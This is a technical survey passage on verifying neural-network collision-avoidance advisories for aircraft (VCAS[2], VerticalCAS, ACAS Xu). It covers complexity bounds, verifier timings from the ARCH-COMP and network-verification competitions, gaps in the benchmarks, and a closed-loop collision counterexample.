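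1. The state has one number for each variable, which is −1 while the variable has no value, 0 for false and 1 for true. One more number will hold the count of true clauses.
2. At each step, the network finds the first variable without a value. The environment then sets that variable to 0 or 1, so the state has two successors.
3. Once every variable has a value, the network counts the true clauses, and a further step stores the count.
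4. The specification contains AX ("in every next state") for each ∀ and EX ("in some next state") for each ∃. It ends with the condition that all the clauses are true.

The example starts at (−1, −1, −1). The environment can move to (0, −1, −1) or (1, −1, −1), and the specification has to hold from both. From (0, −1, −1), setting x₂ to 1 leads to (0, 1, −1) and then to (0, 1, 2), where both clauses are true. From (1, −1, −1), setting x₂ to 0 works in the same way.

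The network and the specification are not much larger than the original formula, so a fast verifier could be used to decide any quantified Boolean formula quickly. AX and EX are special cases of the coalition operators, so the result also applies to neural interpreted systems. It holds even with a single initial state, because the difficulty in this proof comes from alternating between "for every" and "there is" rather than from infinitely many starting altitudes.

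### The upper bound and the gap

The upper bound comes from the size of the monolithic program. Suppose there are K agents and an environment, each with at most b actions, and the formula looks d steps ahead. Let |S| be the length of the system's description and |V(p)| the length of the constraints for a proposition p. The networks and other piecewise-linear functions each need a number of constraints proportional to their size. For the program that the solver receives, Akintunde and colleagues derive these limits:

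- **Some run ends in p being false:** O(bᴷ⁺¹ × (d|S| + |V(p)|)). The program follows one run, so its size grows linearly with d.
- **Every run ends in p being false:** O(b^((K+1)d) × (|S| + |V(p)|)). The program contains the whole tree of runs, so its size grows exponentially with d.

A solver can show that a program is feasible by guessing the values of the binary variables and then solving the remaining linear program, which takes time polynomial in the program's size. Because the program may be exponentially large, finding a counterexample is in NEXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with guessing. The formula is true when no guess works, so verification is in the complementary class, coNEXPTIME.

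This leaves a gap between PSPACE and coNEXPTIME, which remained when Akintunde and colleagues presented the work again in 2023. They asked whether a false formula always has a counterexample that starts from a state whose numbers have only polynomially many digits. If so, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and checking that all runs are safe for k steps is coNP-complete. They had already proved the coNP result for a single agent.

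A standard fact about linear inequalities suggests that the answer is yes. Once the linear piece that applies at each layer of each network and at each step is fixed for every possible run, every later state is a linear function of the starting state. Its coefficients come from multiplying polynomially many matrices, so their length is polynomial. The starting states that give a counterexample with these pieces form a region bounded by linear conditions. There may be exponentially many conditions, but if such a region is non-empty, it contains a point whose length depends only on the number of variables and the length of the longest condition. A verifier could guess such a point and explore the runs one at a time, reusing the same memory.

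If this argument is right, the exponential program comes from the encoding, and polynomial memory is enough. The argument treats boundaries between pieces as the encoding does, and it counts k steps as k separate operators when measuring the formula's length. The result would not make VENMAS faster, because exploring all the runs one at a time can still take exponential time.

Verification would probably take more computation if strategies had to be uniform, meaning that a pilot must act the same way whenever the pilot has the same information. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) studies finite systems described by Boolean variables, where n variables can stand for 2ⁿ states. For these systems, checking ATL with uniform, memoryless strategies is complete for P^NEXP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with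 access to a solver for NEXPTIME problems.

For claims about a single step, He and colleagues find that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the strategy only has to work from the actual state, but P^NEXP-complete if it has to work from every state that the agents consider possible. These results do not transfer directly to a system with real-valued altitudes and a fixed number of steps, but they suggest that checking what a pilot "can" do under the second, stricter reading is computationally demanding even one second ahead.

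### The experiment

Akintunde and colleagues presented the VCAS[2] experiment in September 2020. They checked ⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe and ⟦int⟧Xᵏ safe for one to five steps, starting from altitude differences within 2 ft of −30, 10, 50 and 90 ft. Every check began with climb rates of −5 and 5 ft/s and τ at 25 seconds. They ran the checks with Gurobi 9.0 on an Ubuntu 18.04 computer with an Intel Core i7-7700K processor and 16 GB of memory, and limited each check to one hour.

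The monolithic encoding took the following times, in seconds. A dash means that the check reached the limit.

| Formula | −30 ft | 10 ft | 50 ft | 90 ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟪own⟫X¹ safe | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| ⟪own⟫X² safe | 0.53 | 4.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| ⟪own⟫X³ safe | 303.35 | 994.45 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| ⟪own⟫X⁴ safe | – | – | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| ⟪own⟫X⁵ safe | – | – | 9.63 | 9.22 |
| ⟦int⟧X¹ safe | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
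| ⟦int⟧X² safe | 0.52 | 4.25 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| ⟦int⟧X³ safe | 906.68 | 933.99 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| ⟦int⟧X⁴ safe | – | – | 3.21 | 3.38 |
| ⟦int⟧X⁵ safe | – | – | 9.51 | 9.23 |

The compositional encoding did not finish any check of four or five steps. For shorter checks, each cell shows the time taken to run the programs one after another, then the time taken to run them in parallel.

| Formula | −30 ft | 10 ft | 50 ft | 90 ft |
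|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⟪own⟫X¹ safe | 0.32 / 0.33 | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.32 / 0.34 | 0.97 / 0.48 |
| ⟪own⟫X² safe | 1.29 / 1.67 | 3.16 / 4.07 | 41.82 / 13.63 | 42.64 / 13.88 |
| ⟪own⟫X³ safe | 59.48 / 104.29 | – / – | – / – | – / – |
| ⟦int⟧X¹ safe | 0.32 / 0.35 | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.32 / 0.35 | 0.57 / 0.37 |
| ⟦int⟧X² safe | 1.17 / 1.23 | 2.99 / 3.07 | 5.66 / 2.21 | 5.76 / 2.47 |
| ⟦int⟧X³ safe | 22.14 / 55.20 | 1823.65 / 564.85 | 213.81 / 69.38 | 309.56 / 100.93 |

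The running times in the second table depend mostly on the number of programs. From 50 ft, the two-step checks took 41.82 seconds for 64 programs and 5.66 seconds for 8, or about 0.7 seconds per program in both cases. The three-step check of ⟦int⟧ took 213.81 seconds for 128 programs, or 1.67 seconds per program. At that rate, the 16,384 programs for ⟪own⟫X³ safe would take over seven hours, and the 32,768 programs for ⟦int⟧X⁴ safe would take about fifteen hours.

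Running the programs in parallel made the longer checks from 50 and 90 ft about three times faster, far too little to offset this growth. Running the programs for ⟪own⟫X⁴ safe one after another, at 1.67 seconds each, would take 57 years. Storing them all at once would leave about 16 bytes of the computer's memory for each.

### Why the starting altitude matters so much

Solving time can vary widely with where the aircraft start, even though the counts do not change. The monolithic program for four steps has 30 successor states from every starting altitude, but the solver took about three seconds from 50 ft and failed to finish in an hour from 10 ft.

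A likely reason is how the aircraft are already moving. Without any acceleration, the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship rises by 10 ft every second:

| Start | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | After 4 s | After 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 ft | −20 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 ft | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 50 ft | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| 90 ft | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |

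From 50 or 90 ft, the drift alone brings the aircraft to or past the edge of the 100 ft band within five seconds. There is little need to reverse a separation that is already growing, so the networks may give similar advisories on most branches. Tight bounds can then fix many of the ReLUs as active or inactive before the search begins.

From −30 ft, the aircraft are due to reach the same altitude after about three seconds, and a small change in position may determine which one should climb. From 10 ft, they are still near the middle of the band after four seconds. The result then depends much more on the networks, and the solver has to separate many more cases. This explanation would fit the monolithic times, but it is an inference, because Akintunde and colleagues do not report how many ReLUs the bounds fixed as active or inactive, or which advisories each branch received.

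Akintunde and colleagues suggest that the monolithic encoding does well from 50 and 90 ft because the solver can quickly show that one program with tight bounds is infeasible. They think the compositional encoding does better from −30 and 10 ft because the search can stop once it finds one feasible program. The three-step times from −30 ft support this. The evidence from 10 ft is mixed because only the monolithic encoding finished checking ⟪own⟫X³ safe.

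The times from 50 ft are also hard to reconcile with the model as written, in which ⟪own⟫X² safe has to be false there. Both pilots begin with "clear of conflict" and so have the same options. The intruder's pilot can therefore copy the ownship's first acceleration, which leaves the aircraft at most 52 + 20 + 11.7 = 83.7 ft apart after two seconds. A search that stops at the first counterexample could end early, as it seems to have done from −30 ft after 1.29 seconds. But the check from 50 ft took 41.82 seconds, almost as long as from 90 ft and about seven times as long as the check of ⟦int⟧X² safe, which has an eighth as many programs. The tool therefore seems to have worked through the whole set of programs.

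One possible explanation is that the tool computes a new advisory before the first acceleration, as the single-aircraft model does. If the new advisories let the ownship's pilot accelerate downwards at 9.33 ft/s² and make the intruder's pilot accelerate upwards at 7.33 ft/s² or more, the aircraft would go from 48 ft to at least 101.3 ft apart in two seconds, and the formula could be true. The order of these two steps is worth checking in the code when rebuilding the benchmark, because it also determines whether the one-step results depend on the networks at all.

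### Five seconds out of twenty-five

A five-step check can find faults that appear early. For example, if the networks told both aircraft to climb from −30 ft, the ownship's pilot might be unable to leave the band in time, and the check could reveal this. Akintunde and colleagues chose a bounded logic partly to find such "shallow bugs".

The altitude difference matters most when τ reaches zero, but the experiments stop with τ at 20 seconds or more. Even if the ownship's pilot can get the aircraft more than 100 ft apart at step 5, each system still has at least 20 seconds to issue new advisories, some of which could bring the aircraft back together.

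A "false" result is just as limited, because failing to leave the band within five seconds does not mean that a collision is likely. If neither pilot ever accelerated, all four encounters would end safely. Even from −32 ft, the lowest starting altitude, the drift would put the intruder 218 ft above the ownship by the time horizontal separation was lost.

Checking the full 25 seconds is infeasible with these encodings. The monolithic program would have 67,108,862 successor states. From 50 ft, the time to check ⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe tripled between the fourth and fifth steps. If it only tripled at each further step, the full check would take about a thousand years.

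A modeller could instead use the five steps for the end of the encounter, starting with τ at 5 and the aircraft outside the band, so that the final state is the one that matters. The networks already accept these values of τ, and the number of successor states would stay at 62. The initial states would be harder to handle, because they would have to cover every combination of altitude, climb rates and previous advisories that the first 20 seconds could produce. This wider set would loosen the bounds that made the checks from 50 and 90 ft fast.

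## One equipped aircraft: the VerticalCAS benchmark

Verification is much easier when only the ownship carries the system and the intruder flies level. Several tools now check ten seconds of such an encounter in well under a second, whereas VENMAS could not finish some four-second checks of VCAS[2] in an hour. The single-aircraft benchmark has been part of ARCH-COMP, the annual competition for closed-loop verifiers, since 2020. Most of its published times come from checking only one acceleration for each second of the encounter, but the specification covers every acceleration the pilot may choose.

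### The encounter

Each of the ownship's nine networks takes three inputs (relative altitude h, the ownship's climb rate and τ) and has five hidden layers of 20 units. At the start, the intruder is 129 to 133 ft below the ownship (−133 ≤ h ≤ −129), the previous advisory is "clear of conflict" and τ is 25 seconds. The ownship is descending towards the intruder at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 ft/s, and each rate is a separate problem. The aircraft must be more than 100 ft apart in altitude after each of the first ten seconds, whatever the pilot does.

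Every second, the network issues an advisory and the pilot responds to it immediately. For any advisory other than "clear of conflict", the pilot holds the climb rate if the advisory repeats the previous one and the aircraft already complies. In all other cases, the pilot picks an acceleration from a short list:

| New advisory | Accelerations, as fractions of g | In ft/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −1/8, 0, 1/8 | −4.03, 0, 4.03 |
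| Do not climb; descend at 1500 ft/min or more | −1/3, −7/24, −1/4 | −10.73, −9.39, −8.05 |
| Do not descend; climb at 1500 ft/min or more | 1/4, 7/24, 1/3 | 8.05, 9.39, 10.73 |
| Strengthen descent to 1500 or 2500 ft/min | −1/3 | −10.73 |
| Strengthen climb to 1500 or 2500 ft/min | 1/3 | 10.73 |

Julian and Kochenderfer let a pilot who is clear of conflict choose any acceleration, so the limit of g/8 is specific to the benchmark. The state then changes by

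h′ = h − ḣ − ½ḧ

ḣ′ = ḣ + ḧ

τ′ = τ − 1

where ḣ is the ownship's climb rate and ḧ the chosen acceleration. Sasaki and colleagues print the last line with a plus sign, although their text correctly has τ falling by one each second.

### Checking every pilot choice

Akintunde and colleagues verified this system with VENMAS, first in a paper at the 2020 AAMAS conference on autonomous agents and then, with a more efficient encoding, in their 2021 journal article. They used bounded CTL, in which the property for k steps is

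AXᵏ(h > 100 or h < −100)

This requires the aircraft to be more than 100 ft apart after k seconds in every run. With three accelerations available each second, there are up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of choices over ten seconds.

VENMAS also entered the 2020 competition. Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*, give these results for all ten steps:

| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Result | Steps at which an NMAC is possible | Time (s) |
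|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | safe | none | 1.62 |
| −22.5 | unsafe | 3 | 1.30 |
| −25.5 | unsafe | 2 to 4 | 1.87 |
| −28.5 | unsafe | 2 to 5 | 4.24 |

As in VCAS[2], an "NMAC" here only means that the two aircraft are within 100 ft of each other in altitude. At step 3, they still have 22 seconds before they lose horizontal separation. From all three unsafe starts, the ownship climbs back out of that 100 ft range within the ten steps.

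The journal article adds faster descents, up to 43.5 ft/s. Its times, in seconds, show where the problem becomes hard. A dash means the check reached the one-hour limit.

| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Monolithic, 9 steps | Monolithic, 10 steps | Compositional in parallel, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 171.53 |
| −28.5 | 0.47 | 1.95 | 171.55 |
| −37.5 | 0.75 | 2.66 | 180.81 |
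| −39.0 | 227.91 | 67.79 | 563.37 |
| −39.5 | 65.42 | 1302.12 | 1109.42 |
| −40.0 | 122.29 | 1761.43 | 2167.44 |
| −40.5 | 59.28 | 1552.48 | 3435.29 |
| −43.5 | 8.37 | – | – |

The monolithic time for nine steps increases by a factor of 300 between −37.5 and −39. Akintunde and colleagues suspect that these starts lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the ownship starts 129 ft above the intruder and the pilot always accelerates upwards at 8.05 ft/s². The aircraft are still within 100 ft of each other after nine seconds if the initial descent is faster than about 39.4 ft/s, and after ten seconds if it is faster than about 43.2 ft/s. Near these speeds, a small difference in one acceleration can change the result, so the solver cannot discard many branches early.

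For the easier starts, the compositional encoding takes about three times as long with each extra step, because it creates a separate program for each sequence of choices. The bounds alone rule out all of these programs, so most of the 170 seconds goes into generating programs that never reach the solver.

### From 2020 to 2026

Only two of the four tools in the 2020 competition, VENMAS and NNV, produced results for VerticalCAS, and they disagreed. NNV is a MATLAB toolbox that computes reachable sets, which contain every state the system can be in at a given time. The organisers had allowed tools that couldn't handle the pilot's free choice of acceleration to use a fixed rule to pick one each second. Under the "middle" rule, the pilot always takes the middle value on the list, and under the "worst" rule, the one that brings the ownship closer to the intruder. NNV reported all four starts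 as unsafe under both rules, but VENMAS had proved the start at −19.5 safe for every choice, including those made under either rule.

NNV's result for that start was almost certainly wrong. Using a later version of NNV, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2022) list the start as safe under both rules in *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report*, but they do not explain the change. The earlier sets may have touched the unsafe band only because the approximation made them too large.

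CORA, another MATLAB tool for reachable sets, joined in 2022 and gave the same eight verdicts as the new NNV. JuliaReach only simulated ten runs, which cannot prove safety, and its entry in the 2023 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues was still a simulation. POLAR, which also joined in 2022, skipped the benchmark because its interface could not express the dynamics. Most of these tools are designed for a single network and continuous time, while VerticalCAS switches between nine networks once a second. CORA and JuliaReach both needed custom code to handle the benchmark.

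By 2025, the results from four tools agreed. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) gives complete results for NNV, CORA and CROWN-Reach, which extends the network verifier α,β-CROWN to closed loops. JuliaReach now computed reachable sets too, but only under the middle rule. NNV took 3.4 to 5.4 seconds per problem, and the other tools took less than half a second.

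NNV did not take part in 2026. These are the results and times, in seconds, that Sasaki and colleagues give for the three tools that ran the benchmark:

| Rule | Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Result | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| middle | −19.5 | verified | 0.215 | 0.281 | 0.022 |
| middle | −22.5 | verified | 0.129 | 0.386 | 0.001 |
| middle | −25.5 | falsified | 0.065 | 0.030 | 0.0003 |
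| middle | −28.5 | falsified | 0.064 | 0.034 | 0.0003 |
| worst | −19.5 | verified | 0.118 | 0.269 | not run |
| worst | −22.5 | falsified | 0.061 | 0.204 | not run |
| worst | −25.5 | falsified | 0.042 | 0.030 | not run |
| worst | −28.5 | falsified | 0.032 | 0.040 | not run |

The fourth entrant, immrax, assumes that the network acts continuously rather than once per second, and has no VerticalCAS results.

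Falsifying is usually faster than verifying because one bad run is enough. CORA and CROWN-Reach both run random simulations to look for one. CORA then confirms it with a reachable set, since a plain simulation is subject to rounding errors.

The times have not improved steadily. For the first row of the table, CORA took 0.05 seconds in 2022, 0.38 in 2023, 0.197 in 2025 and 0.215 in 2026. In 2022 the developers ran their tools on their own computers, and since 2023 the competition has used a shared server. The verdicts are better supported than in 2020, because several tools that work in different ways now agree on them, which makes a bug in any one tool less worrying. But the results that cover every pilot choice still come from VENMAS in 2020, and VENMAS did not enter the competition in 2022, 2025 or 2026.

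### What a fixed acceleration leaves out

A short calculation explains why these runs are so fast. If the pilot applies the same acceleration a in every second, the relative altitude after k seconds is

hₖ = h₀ − kḣ₀ − ½ak²

Suppose the networks ask for a climb from the first second and keep asking. The middle rule then gives a = 9.39 and the worst rule a = 8.05. The smallest altitude difference, in feet, over the ten steps from a start 129 ft above the intruder is:

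| Initial climb rate (ft/s) | Worst rule | Middle rule |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | 106.1 | 108.8 |
| −22.5 | 97.7 | 102.8 |
| −25.5 | 88.7 | 94.8 |
| −28.5 | 79.4 | 85.8 |

The entries below 100 are exactly the five problems that the tools falsify. A verifier still has to establish which advisories the networks give. CROWN-Reach does so by bounding the nine scores at each step and checking that the same advisory is selected throughout the set. While it is, every altitude in the starting interval shifts by the same amount, so the reachable set does not split and is still only 4 ft wide after ten seconds.

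If the pilot is free to choose any acceleration from 8.05 to 10.73 ft/s² throughout, the altitudes can spread over another 134 ft in ten seconds, and the climb rates over 27 ft/s. A set that large may contain states with different advisories.

For the start at −22.5, the simplification hides the fact that the benchmark's actual specification is false. The tools verify this start under the middle rule, but a pilot who complies a little more gently can end up in the NMAC band. In the VENMAS trace, the pilot accelerates at 8.05 ft/s² three times and comes within 97.7 ft of the intruder's altitude. "Verified" in that row therefore applies only to a pilot who follows the middle rule.

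The saving in time is also smaller than it looks. VENMAS covered every choice from −19.5 in 1.62 seconds on a desktop computer. A tool based on reachable sets could also follow each sequence of accelerations separately. Sequences that begin the same way can share their first steps, which leaves 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,572 one-second steps. These would take about nine seconds at JuliaReach's speed from −22.5, and about 17 minutes at CORA's speed for the worst rule from −19.5. Both estimates assume that no set splits between two advisories. Even so, full coverage seems feasible here, and a future edition of the competition could reasonably require it.

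### Must steering towards the intruder be the worst case?

If the worst rule covered the worst case, a tool could verify that rule alone, without following the other sequences. Whether it does depends on the advisories.

If the accelerations in successive seconds are a₁, a₂, …, aₖ, then

hₖ = h₀ − kḣ₀ − (k − ½)a₁ − (k − 3⁄2)a₂ − … − ½aₖ

Every acceleration has a negative coefficient. So for a fixed sequence of advisories, while the ownship stays above the intruder, choosing the lowest permitted acceleration each second, as the worst rule does, brings the two aircraft as close as possible at every step.

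But the pilot's choices affect the next advisory. A pilot who climbs slowly may trigger a stronger advisory, which permits only g/3, while one who climbs slightly faster may not. Julian and colleagues explain that VerticalCAS cannot issue a strong climb or descent straight after "clear of conflict", so the stronger advisory could come in the second second at the earliest.

Take a start at 129 ft above the intruder with a climb rate of −23 ft/s, and suppose the first advisory is CL1500. Suppose also that a pilot who accelerates at 8.05 ft/s² then gets "strengthen climb", while one who accelerates at 9.39 gets CL1500 again and eases off to 8.05. These advisories are invented for illustration. The altitude differences are:

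| Pilot's accelerations (ft/s²) | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.05, 10.73, 10.73 | 110.0 | 100.4 | 101.6 |
| 9.39, 8.05, 8.05 | 110.7 | 101.1 | 99.6 |

The first pilot follows the worst rule and stays safe, while the second starts by steering away more strongly and enters the NMAC band. Following the rule therefore does not always produce the worst case, so a proof that uses it does not automatically cover every choice.

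For the four published starts, though, the worst rule gives the right verdicts, because VENMAS reached the same ones when the pilot could choose freely. Two of its counterexamples mix accelerations, but this doesn't show that mixing is more dangerous, because the solver returns any run that violates the property, not necessarily the one with the closest approach. From −25.5, for instance, the pilot uses 8.05, 8.05, 9.39 and 8.05, and the aircraft are 97.4 ft apart after four seconds. Using 8.05 throughout would leave them 95.4 ft apart if the advisories stayed the same.

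A tool could make the shortcut sound by first proving that the pilot's choices do not affect the advisory. It would compute the full range of altitudes and climb rates at each step and check that the advisory is the same throughout that range. Where this check fails, the tool would have to branch.

### Two details to check when rebuilding the benchmark

The competition reports misprint the advisory targets in ft/s instead of ft/min, and different tools seem to have used different units. From the start at −19.5 under the middle rule, a pilot who stops accelerating after reaching 25 ft/s (1500 ft/min) ends at most about 290 ft above the intruder, while one aiming for 1500 ft/s never stops accelerating and ends up to about 410 ft above. The altitude axis goes down to −300 ft in NNV's 2022 plot and to −500 ft in CROWN-Reach's 2026 plot, which suggests that NNV's run used the converted target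 and CROWN-Reach's did not. The difference does not affect the verdicts, because the closest approach comes in the first four seconds, before any of these pilots reaches 25 ft/s. It could matter in a longer check.

The other detail is the unit of the climb rate that the networks receive. In the original description by Julian and Kochenderfer, this input is in ft/min. The benchmark's equations of motion treat −22.5 as ft/s, and in the competition's description the network receives the same number, with no mention of a conversion. If the networks expect ft/min, this input represents an almost level aircraft instead of one descending at 1350 ft/min, and the benchmark would be testing advisories for the wrong situation.

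### Why these times cannot be compared with those for VCAS[2]

It is tempting to set ten steps in 0.2 seconds beside the much slower five-step checks of VCAS[2] and attribute the difference to the second aircraft. Too much else differs:

- **The networks.** Each VerticalCAS network here has 100 ReLUs. In VCAS[2] each has 315, and both aircraft need one at every step.
- **The choices.** The competition runs fix the acceleration, so each starting state has one run. In VCAS[2] two pilots choose freely between two options each.
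- **The property.** The single-aircraft specification is about all runs, which takes much less computation to check than a strategic formula such as ⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe.
- **The starting states.** The single aircraft begins outside the NMAC band, and the pairs begin inside it.

The methods also differ. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach compute reachable sets, while VENMAS solves mixed-integer programs. The fairest comparison available uses VENMAS for both, since Akintunde and colleagues ran both experiments on the same type of processor, but the first, third and fourth differences remain. A more informative experiment would keep the VCAS[2] networks and starting positions and check both ⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe and ⟦own, int⟧Xᵏ safe, which covers all runs. The difference between the two running times would then come from the strategic operator alone.

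### Proofs that cover the whole encounter

Ten seconds from τ = 25 still leaves 15 seconds in which the advisories could go wrong. Two lines of work avoid this limit.

Julian and Kochenderfer's reachability method follows encounters until the horizontal separation is gone. It works on the whole state space instead of a narrow starting interval:

1. Divide the state space into small cells.
2. Use a network verifier to find every advisory that the network could give somewhere in each cell.
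3. For each of these advisories, and for the full range of accelerations it permits, mark every cell that the aircraft could be in one second later.
4. Repeat from the marked cells until τ reaches zero.

If no marked cell at τ = 0 touches the NMAC band, no encounter that the model allows can end in an NMAC. Since τ never exceeds 40 seconds in VerticalCAS, this covers the entire encounter. The method also handles a continuous range of accelerations, whereas VENMAS handles three values. It is inexact, however, because it marks a whole cell even if the aircraft can reach only part of it, so an unsafe cell may be a false alarm. Smaller cells reduce the error but require more network queries.

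With this method, Julian and Kochenderfer proved that networks that issue vertical advisories can be safe under bounded pilot responses. When they loosened those bounds, they found potentially unsafe encounters.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, removes the time limit. Differential dynamic logic is a logic for proving properties of systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Jeannin and colleagues had already used it to prove the safety of an envelope for collision avoidance, which specifies the acceptable advisories for each state. They proved that, from any state in a certain region C, every acceptable advisory keeps the system free of collisions and inside C.

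What remains is a property of the network alone:

for every state s in C, the advisory N(s) is acceptable in s.

If this holds, safety follows by induction. The encounter starts in C, and whenever the state is in C, the network picks an acceptable advisory, which keeps the next state in C. The logical proof already covers the aircraft's motion, so the network verifier doesn't have to follow the aircraft through time. This turns a closed-loop question into an open-loop one, as Julian and colleagues did with their safe regions. But the boundaries of such regions are curved, since an aircraft under constant acceleration follows a parabola, and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Julian and colleagues approximated the boundaries with straight lines. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer split the curved conditions into linear queries and add exact reasoning where the approximation is too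 coarse to be conclusive.

They proved some of the VerticalCAS networks safe without a time limit against an intruder in level flight. For others, they found regions of states in which the network's advisory falls outside the envelope. Such a region is weaker evidence than a VENMAS counterexample, which is a complete run from a stated start. The system may never enter the region, or a later advisory may still prevent the collision. The approach also needs a proved envelope, which may be the hardest part to supply for a new type of vehicle.

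"Safe" means something different in these proofs than in the competition. The run from −22.5 that brings the aircraft within 98 ft at τ = 22 counts as a failure in the competition. In the proofs that cover the whole encounter, it counts as safe as long as the aircraft are far enough apart vertically when they meet. A system could therefore fail the ten-step benchmark and still be provably free of NMACs.

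All of these proofs also assume that the pilot obeys within stated limits. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out that a human pilot may respond late, and may even be accelerating in the opposite direction when the advisory arrives. If the model allows this at every step, a pilot can defeat any advisory system, so the verdict is always "unsafe". The paper therefore assigns probabilities to the pilot's responses and computes an upper bound on the probability of an NMAC, using a network verifier to find the advisories possible in each cell.

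## ACAS Xu: verified network properties and closed-loop collisions

The ACAS Xu networks, which advise turns instead of climbs, are among the most widely used benchmarks for open-loop verification. The best tools can now prove or disprove each standard property of these networks in under two minutes. But in closed loop, the same networks can steer an aircraft into a near mid-air collision (NMAC) that would not have happened without them.

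### The standard properties

*Reluplex* specifies ten properties that the networks should satisfy. Each property defines a region of inputs and restricts the five scores that a network may produce there. The inputs are the distance to the intruder (ρ), the intruder's bearing from the ownship (θ, with zero straight ahead and positive angles to the left), the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's (ψ), and the speeds of the two aircraft. A network issues the advisory with the lowest score, so it issues "clear of conflict" when y_COC is the lowest of the five.

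Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, list all ten as constraints. Three of them are:

| | Property 1 | Property 3 | Property 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation | distant, much slower intruder | intruder close and head-on | ownship catching up with an intruder straight ahead |
| ρ (ft) | at least 55,948 | 1,500 to 1,800 | 1,500 to 1,800 |
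| θ (rad) | any | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| ψ (rad) | any | at least 3.10 | 0 |
| Ownship's speed (ft/s) | at least 1,145 | at least 980 | at least 1,000 |
| Intruder's speed (ft/s) | at most 60 | at least 960 | 700 to 800 |
| Required output | y_COC ≤ 1500 | y_COC is not the lowest score | y_COC is not the lowest score |

To check property 3, a verifier searches the property's input region for an input that makes y_COC no higher than any of the other four scores. This condition adds four linear inequalities to the constraints for the network.

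Property 2 has the same inputs as property 1 but requires only that "clear of conflict" not get the highest score, which marks the worst option. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues criticise property 1 because the limit of 1500 reflects how the designers scaled the scores and has no meaning for the aircraft. They would prefer a property that requires "clear of conflict" to get the best score. A network could advise a strong turn away from an intruder ten miles off and still satisfy properties 1 and 2.

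### From days to seconds

In 2017, checking one of these properties took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. The 2026 competition for network verifiers allowed 116 seconds per check. According to Ladner and colleagues, it checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. These 186 instances fit into six hours.

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved | Penalised |
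|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 2 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 3 | 0 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 2 | 1 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 9 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 94 | 0 |

The leading tools finished well within the time limit on the first instances in the results list. PyRAT took one to six seconds on each of the first 50. Faster hardware accounts for part of the progress since 2017, but the choice of method still matters a lot. On one instance, PyRAT took 2.1 seconds, NNV took 65 and another tool, ACT, took 99.

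SuperSimple is a deliberately basic baseline that searches for a counterexample, computes bounds once without splitting cases, and then stops. It settles half the instances, and the other half need a more thorough search. Vibecheck's developers wrote it with Claude Code in about two months.

Three tools achieved perfect scores, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes the best tools. One response is Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more units whose on-off state is uncertain. The 2026 competition included ACAS Xu instances that Relusplitter had made harder. Another approach is to replace the fixed input region with noisy inputs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this and bounds the probability that a property holds.

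At least 32 of the 47 refuted instances breach the properties as first stated. *Reluplex* applied property 2 to 36 of the networks, and properties 3 and 4 to 42 each. The competition tested all three properties on all 45 networks, which added 9 + 3 + 3 = 15 instances that the original requirements did not cover. A breach is not necessarily dangerous. A network that breaches property 2 ranks "clear of conflict" last for some distant, slow intruder, which would probably cause an unnecessary turn.

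### A collision that none of the ten properties forbids

Even if the networks had passed every instance, the aircraft would not necessarily stay apart, as a run in Bak and Tran's *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* shows.

The ownship flies at 114 ft/s, and an intruder at the same altitude approaches from behind at 1,100 ft/s, starting 61,462 ft away and slightly to the left. Calculating from the published starting state, if neither turned, the intruder would cross behind the ownship and pass about 4,250 ft to its right. The networks issue "clear of conflict" for seven seconds, then advise a weak right turn for 47 seconds, followed by a mixture of weak and strong right turns. By the end, the ownship has turned 88 degrees into the intruder's path, and the aircraft are 254 ft apart.

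All ten properties could be true and this collision would still occur, because none of them restricts any advisory in this run. Properties 1 to 4 apply only when the ownship flies at 980 ft/s or more. Two others concern a network that the run uses, but one covers only intruders slower than 400 ft/s and the other only intruders on almost exactly the opposite heading. The remaining four concern networks for aircraft at least five seconds from losing vertical separation, which in this run is already lost.

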